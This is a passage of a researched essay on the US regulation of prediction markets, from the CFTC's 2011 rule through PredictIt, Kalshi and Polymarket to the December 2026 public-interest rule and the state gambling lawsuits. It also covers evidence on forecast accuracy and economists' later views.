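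In the 2008 release, the CFTC asked whether it should prohibit contracts on assassination or terrorism, and under what legal authority. Dodd-Frank supplied that authority, but its list of activities also included "gaming", which it did not define. In 2011 the CFTC implemented the provision through Regulation 40.11, which barred exchanges from listing contracts on any of the five listed activities and allowed the Commission to suspend a doubtful contract for a 90-day review. The agency amended the regulation in 2026.

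The first major test came on 19 December 2011, when the North American Derivatives Exchange (Nadex), formerly HedgeStreet, self-certified contracts on the 2012 federal elections. Self-certification lets a registered exchange list a contract by declaring that it complies with the law, without waiting for approval. The CFTC (2012) began a review on 3 January and asked Nadex to suspend the contracts. In April it prohibited them, finding that they involved gaming and were contrary to the public interest.

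The Commission judged the public interest using the economic purpose test, which Congress had repealed in 2000. As Ozimek recounts, it concluded that election contracts were not useful for hedging because the specific economic consequences of an election are unpredictable. It also worried that traders might vote for the candidate they had bet on.

The first reason was open to challenge because Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz had found in 2007 that Republican presidential victories were associated with higher share prices and bond yields, which gave some investors a risk to hedge. Nineteen academics, including Zitzewitz, told the CFTC in 2012 that political markets could help investors hedge it. The concern about votes was hard to reconcile with the agency's record, because its staff had tolerated election contracts on the Iowa Electronic Markets for twenty years. Low stakes might explain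 the difference, since a $500 position gives a trader less reason to change a vote than a larger one would.

Commercial trading from abroad ended soon afterwards. In November 2012 the CFTC sued Intrade for offering Americans contracts on gold, currencies, bank failures and other subjects, in breach of a 2005 settlement. Intrade closed all its US accounts, although the suit was not about elections. Trading volume collapsed, and the exchange shut down in March 2013, citing "financial irregularities".

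### PredictIt

The closest thing to the economists' safe harbor was the no-action letter that Victoria University of Wellington (2014), in New Zealand, requested from CFTC staff on 26 August 2014. The letter would let the university run a nonprofit market for Americans, modeled on Iowa's. The market became known as PredictIt. The university proposed to admit 5,000 traders to each contract, instead of Iowa's maximum of 2,000, and to let each invest $850, roughly Iowa's $500 adjusted for inflation since 1992. Under the earlier assumptions, a trader who put $850 into one contract would expect to gain about $112.

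The university used the *Science* article to support its case, but mistakenly described the article as a letter to the CFTC. It quoted the request that regulators let researchers experiment with market design, and noted that the 22 authors had proposed no limit on the number of traders. It also said that its $850 limit compared favorably with their figure of $2,000. But the $2,000 was for a person's total deposits at an exchange, whereas the $850 applied to each contract, so someone with the maximum in three contracts would have had $2,550 at stake.

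The request also addressed the critics' concerns about liquidity, arguing that a market with few traders gives each of them too much influence over the price, and that inactive members could use up places under a low cap. The university also wanted to advertise, which Iowa had agreed not to do. A US company, Aristotle, would verify each trader's age and identity and process payments. The university promised to list no contracts on terrorism, assassination or war.

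CFTC staff granted the letter on 29 October (CFTC, 2014). The market had to be small, nonprofit and for academic purposes only, with unpaid faculty oversight and no brokers or commissions. It could offer contracts on elections and economic indicators. Unlike the proposed safe harbor, the letter covered a single applicant and did not preempt state law. Staff could also withdraw it.

On 4 August 2022 the CFTC (2022) announced that its staff had withdrawn the letter. The staff said the university had not kept to its terms but did not explain how. They gave the market until 15 February 2023 to close its remaining contracts. Aristotle sued, along with several traders and academics who used the data. In March 2023 CFTC staff replaced the withdrawal with a new letter setting out an initial determination against the market. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in July that the original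 withdrawal was probably arbitrary because staff had given no real explanation, and it ordered an injunction that kept PredictIt open while the case continued. The ruling gave a no-action letter more protection than its wording had suggested.

In 2025 CFTC staff amended the letter and removed the limit of 5,000 traders. PredictIt's lawyers had told them that new traders could not enter popular contracts once they filled up, and that the resulting lack of liquidity distorted the data. Staff also raised the investment limit to match the federal limit on an individual's campaign contributions, then $3,500. They thought the new limit would still keep the market small.

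## Commercial markets and the co-authors' later judgments, 2020 to 2026

PredictIt stayed small because its no-action letter required it to. Kalshi, a New York company, instead registered with the CFTC as a designated contract market in November 2020, which let it serve the general public for profit. Tetlock and Hahn had considered the rules for such exchanges too expensive for the markets they wanted, but Kalshi had investors to pay for compliance.

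### From elections to sports

In June 2023 Kalshi self-certified contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. The CFTC prohibited them in September for much the same reasons it had given Nadex in 2012, and Kalshi sued. A year later Judge Jia Cobb, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled for the exchange. She read "gaming" as playing games, or playing them for stakes, which did not include elections. She also found that the contracts involved no other activity listed in the statute, so the CFTC had no power to consider whether they were against the public interest. Kalshi opened trading on the presidential race weeks before the 2024 election, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

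The ruling helped much less with sports, because a football match is a game, and Kalshi had argued in court that "gaming" covered contracts on games. Kalshi began listing sports contracts in January 2025 anyway, and the CFTC let them trade.

Its main rival, Polymarket, started in 2020 as an exchange for cryptocurrency users. It shut out Americans after paying the CFTC a $1.4 million penalty in 2022. According to Morrow, it launched a US-facing site in May 2026. Total prediction-market volume passed $25 billion in March 2026 alone, according to LexBlog.

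### The rule of December 2026

In 2024 the CFTC proposed to treat every contract involving an activity on the Dodd-Frank list as contrary to the public interest. The CFTC (2026) withdrew that plan in February. In June it published a replacement, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), which set out factors for judging contracts and defined "gaming". On 4 December it approved the final rule, which amends Regulation 40.11.

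According to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), the final rule has two steps. The Commission first asks whether a contract involves a listed activity. If it does, the Commission weighs benefits such as hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation and inside information. It must begin a review within 10 days of the listing and finish within 90. An exchange cannot list a contract that fails the review.

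According to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), a contract "involves" an activity only if something that happens in that activity determines the payout. A contract on a casino company's share price would therefore presumably not be reviewed, although the company's business is gambling.

For sports, the CFTC distinguishes between the broad outcome of an event and a single action within it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC proposes new rules for events contracts on prediction markets*, a law firm's summary of the June proposal, describes contracts on broad outcomes as largely permitted. The doubtful contracts in June were "micro-bets" and those on injuries, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming, Draws Line on Micro-Bets*. The final rule keeps this distinction because in-game actions are easier to manipulate. For example, a pitcher has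 more control over where the next ball goes than over who wins the game.

The benefits that the CFTC will weigh are similar to those in Hahn and Tetlock's "economic purpose test", which required a contract to offer hedging or valuable information. But Hahn and Tetlock would have required contracts to pass their test before being admitted. The CFTC will apply its own test only to contracts on listed activities, so a contract on something else, such as the release date of a video game, needs no economic purpose. Even for listed activities, the June proposal required the CFTC to make a finding against a contract before prohibiting it.

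On 3 December the CFTC also proposed rules on how exchanges and brokers sell event contracts. According to Gayed, the rules would limit advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style displays of odds and funding by credit card. "The Promise of Prediction Markets" had also raised concerns about vulnerable customers, but proposed capping deposits and barring brokers.

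### The courts and state gambling law

Neither the June proposal nor the final rule's test for individual contracts settles whether states can enforce their gambling laws against a federally registered exchange. Kalshi argues that its sports contracts are swaps, a class of derivative that Congress put under the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction in the Dodd-Frank Act. The statutory definition covers contracts whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A championship has such consequences for sponsors, broadcasters and bars. But if those consequences are enough, an ordinary sports bet could be a swap too, and Congress has never said it meant to abolish state regulation of sportsbooks.

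Four federal appeals courts have ruled, and three have gone against Kalshi:

- The Third Circuit ruled for Kalshi against New Jersey in April 2026, holding that federal regulators have exclusive oversight. ABC News' *Why is New Jersey taking the legal battle over prediction markets* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general on what this could mean: a multibillion-dollar gaming industry free of state sports-gaming laws.
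- The Ninth Circuit ruled for Nevada on 28 August. It found that Kalshi had not shown it was likely to win on preemption.
- The Sixth Circuit ruled 3–0 for Ohio and Tennessee in September. Tupikova (2026), in *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*, reports that the judges held the sports contracts were not swaps and that federal commodities law would not shield them from state law.
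- The Fourth Circuit ruled 2–1 for Maryland in November, according to Halvorsen (2026), in *Fourth Circuit backs Maryland against Kalshi in markets case*.

The CFTC has taken Kalshi's side. In October it began two rulemakings to establish that sports event contracts are swaps and sportsbook wagers are not, VitalLaw reported. Kalshi then asked the full Sixth Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the proposals "substantially undermine" the September ruling, according to Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*.

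Late that month the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. A day later Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies. In *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, Vladeck (2026) counted three petitions before the Supreme Court on 9 November and expected that the justices would have to take up the question. New Jersey had filed one of them. Tupikova (2026) reported in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* that by early October, Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia had urged the Court to take New Jersey's case.

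The December rule may weaken one of the states' arguments. Kalshi's spokesperson told ABC News that the Ninth Circuit had accepted the principle of federal jurisdiction and ruled against the company only because of a regulation that the CFTC was rewriting. Under the old Regulation 40.11, exchanges could not list gaming contracts, which made it awkward to claim federal protection for them. The new text removes that difficulty but has much less bearing on the Sixth Circuit's ruling, which depended on what Congress meant by a swap.

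### The 2008 terms and the 2026 markets

| | Proposal in *Science*, 2008 | Kalshi and Polymarket, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Deposits of perhaps $2,000 per person per year at each exchange | Virtually no cap |
| Profit | None; fees only to recover costs | Commercial companies |
| Intermediaries | No brokers or paid advisers | Brokers such as Robinhood sell Kalshi-style contracts to retail customers |
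| Sports | "Presumably" excluded | Half or more of trading on Kalshi |
| Preemption | Congress to grant it to small markets | Claimed under existing law; appeals courts 3–1 against |

Estimates of how much of Kalshi's trading comes from sports vary. Morrow's CNN article of June 2026 cites a figure from the research firm TickerTracker that puts sports at about 84% of volume over the previous month, or $18.5 billion. That includes sports-heavy parlays, which pay only if several outcomes all happen. Kalshi pointed CNN to its own dashboard, where sports without parlays made up about half of volume. If the two counts cover similar periods and the same total, parlays account for most of the gap. Parlays are also hard to defend as forecasts, since few people need to know the chance that several particular teams will all win.

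TickerTracker estimated that sports made up about 99% of volume, or $2.1 billion, on Polymarket's US site in the same month. On Polymarket's larger international site, sports' average share for the year was below 50%. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* cites reports that sports made up more than 85% of volume on Kalshi, which is close to TickerTracker's estimate.

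The stakes have grown as well. Gayed, citing the final rule, reports about $6 billion in sports volume across 1.55 million customer accounts in December 2025, or roughly $3,900 per account. Volume can exceed deposits because customers can trade the same money many times, but such a figure is hard to imagine under a cap of $2,000 a year.

A higher limit does make some hedging possible. In June 2026 a Manhattan bar promised free drinks if the New York Knicks won the first game of the basketball finals, and hedged by putting $5,000 on the Knicks. They won, and the bar made $8,000, nearly enough to cover the drinks. In 2008 Wolfers and his co-authors had conceded that nobody could hedge much with $2,000, but they had not expected people to hedge with sports contracts.

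### What the new markets show about forecasting

Arrow and colleagues claimed that market prices could improve economic forecasts and guide monetary policy. Anthony Diercks, Jared Katz and Jonathan Wright tested the forecasting claim in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026). Kalshi lists contracts on a range of possible values for inflation, unemployment and the Federal Reserve's interest rate, so the prices together give a probability distribution for each. The paper compares forecasts drawn from these distributions with surveys of professionals and interest-rate futures.

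The outcome that Kalshi's traders thought most likely on the day before a Federal Reserve meeting had always occurred. Kalshi forecast headline consumer-price inflation better than the Bloomberg consensus of professional forecasters, by a statistically significant margin. The two were about equally good at forecasting unemployment and core inflation, which excludes food and energy.

This is better evidence than the small sample of Goldman Sachs auctions that Wolfers and Zitzewitz had in 2004. The perfect record on interest rates is less impressive than it sounds, since the Federal Reserve holds only eight scheduled meetings a year and usually lets investors know what to expect. The inflation result is harder to discount. The comparison does not test whether anyone made a better decision because of these prices.

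The evidence from elections is more mixed. Polymarket gave Donald Trump better odds in 2024 than the leading polls and pundits did, and he won. But one result is weak evidence about which probability was right. If one forecaster gives the winner a 60% chance and another gives 50%, the win favors the first by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 to 1.

In *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election* (2025), Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang examined over 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the campaign on the Iowa Electronic Markets, PredictIt, Kalshi and Polymarket. On PredictIt, 93% of markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. These figures don't strictly rank the exchanges, because each listed different questions and some were easier to predict. Still, PredictIt, where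 nobody could put more than $850 into a contract, did at least as well as exchanges with far more money. That supports the view in "The Promise of Prediction Markets" that small stakes are enough, and counts against the critics who thought a low cap would ruin the forecasts.

Clinton and Huang also found that prices for the same outcome differed between exchanges, and that the opportunities to profit from these differences were greatest in the final two weeks. If one exchange sells a contract on Trump at 60 cents and another sells one on Kamala Harris at 37, a trader can buy both for 97 cents and collect $1 if either candidate wins. Traders in an efficient market would close such a gap quickly. Fees and the trouble of moving money between exchanges may explain why they did not, but at least one of the two prices must have been a poor summary of what traders knew.

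Another problem is adverse selection, the risk that whoever wants to trade with you knows more than you do. Wolfers gave an example in *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become*, a July 2026 post in his newsletter Platypus Economics. A White House teleprompter operator had made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on what the president would say, while scrolling the words onto the screen.

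Paul Milgrom, another of the 22 authors, had modeled the general problem with Lawrence Glosten in 1985. In a simple version, an event has a 50% chance, a share *μ* of traders know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. A dealer has to quote prices without knowing who is who. When the event is going to happen, the next order is a purchase with probability *μ* + (1 − *μ*)/2, and when it is not, with probability (1 − *μ*)/2. These two add up to 1, so after seeing a purchase the dealer should put the chance of the event at

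(1 + *μ*)/2

and will lose money by selling for less. If 10% of traders are insiders, the dealer has to charge 55 cents to sell the contract and pay only 45 cents to buy it. Everyone else bears that cost, and if there are enough insiders they stop trading.

The *Science* article attributed a market's accuracy to better-informed traders, and the teleprompter operator's bets presumably made prices more accurate. But nobody benefits much from learning a president's words a few minutes early, and the other traders lost $100,000 to the operator. The deposit cap would have limited their losses.

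### The co-authors in 2026

Wolfers told CNN, "This is not the future any of us were hoping for", but he still thinks markets collect information very efficiently and that most of the alternatives are worse. In his July post he wrote that market odds had beaten the polls, the pundits and the forecaster Nate Silver. If he mainly meant 2024, he was applying a weaker standard than he applied to Erikson in 2008, when he considered four elections too few.

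Wolfers objects to people using the markets mostly for sports betting. He estimated that sports made up roughly 90% of the money on Kalshi or Polymarket, which is consistent with TickerTracker's count but not Kalshi's own, and called the result "a backdoor sportsbook". As a teenager working for bookmakers at Australian racetracks, he had taken a five-dollar bet from a coworker who "didn't bet". Six months later, the coworker was betting thousands of dollars a race and stealing from his family.

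Wolfers argues against sports betting by weighing its harms against its benefits. Of 100 people who bet on a baseball game, perhaps one or two are compulsive gamblers, and he asks whether the slightly greater enjoyment of the other 98 is worth two ruined lives. With two compulsive gamblers, the answer is yes only if each loses less than 49 times what an ordinary bettor gains, and few people would put the harm of a ruined life that low. The argument is weakest in assuming that the bets cause the ruin, since some of these gamblers would find a sportsbook or a casino anyway.

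Danny Funt, who wrote a book on the sports-betting boom, told CNN that nobody had done a robust national study of gambling prevalence in more than 25 years. A New York Federal Reserve study found a surge in credit delinquencies, especially among people under 40, in states that have legalized sports gambling since 2018. The study concerned sportsbooks, but prediction markets offer a similar product to anyone over 18, including in states that never legalized sports gambling.

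Wolfers sees "a reasonable case for shut it all down" if the only alternative is "unfettered laissez-faire gambling", but he does not say that those are the only choices. In July he said he did not know the exact right policy for America and complained that the country had never had "a grown-up debate" about it. He also thought that sensible regulation could fix the problem of insiders.

Robin Hanson told CNN that he doesn't mind the sports betting and worries more about a backlash that would hold the industry back. He argued that information is valuable because it improves decisions, and that larger markets will in time bring more competition, customers and legal precedents. This is consistent with the views he gave in 2008. So far, though, the precedents have been mostly bad for the industry, and the states sued over sports contracts.

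Eric Zitzewitz thinks the platforms may be getting unfair treatment. He pointed to a "proliferation of really interesting markets", such as those on corporate earnings, that readers of the news might miss, and suggested that the fun markets draw attention to them. Chris Hibbert had made the same argument against the economists' proposal in 2007. Kalshi's accurate inflation forecasts show that useful markets can exist on an exchange full of sports bettors, but not that they need those bettors, since PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets managed without them.

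Robert Forsythe, who helped start the Iowa market in 1988, still believes in the basic usefulness of prediction markets, according to Morrow. Most of the economists CNN interviewed did not want a ban.

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects the premise that the co-authors still share. In *No One Buys Corn in the Corn Market*, Recht (2026) argues that prediction markets do not produce probabilities "in any reasonable sense, in theory or in practice", and do not inform decisions. He writes that corn futures began as a sensible way for farmers and buyers to fix a price in advance, then became something people trade without handling corn. Prediction markets, in his view, are even further removed from trade in real goods, and only the gambling is left. He also notes that the *Science* article praised free markets two months after the Federal Reserve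 had to rescue the bank Bear Stearns. Kalshi and Polymarket, he writes, are using old academic arguments to get around state gambling laws.

Manski's model gives Recht some theoretical support, because it allows the average belief to be far from the price. But Recht's claim is too strong in practice. Prices that forecast inflation better than the professional consensus contain information, whatever they are called, and markets can be useful without being perfectly efficient. Recht's corn example also partly undermines his claim, because he accepts that futures still protect farmers and buyers when no corn changes hands.

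His claim about decisions is better supported. "The Promise of Prediction Markets" predicted that markets would help companies invest and governments set policy, but neither the inflation forecasts nor the election prices show that anyone has made better decisions because of them. As for gambling, even by Kalshi's own figures, sports account for about half of its trading, not counting parlays.
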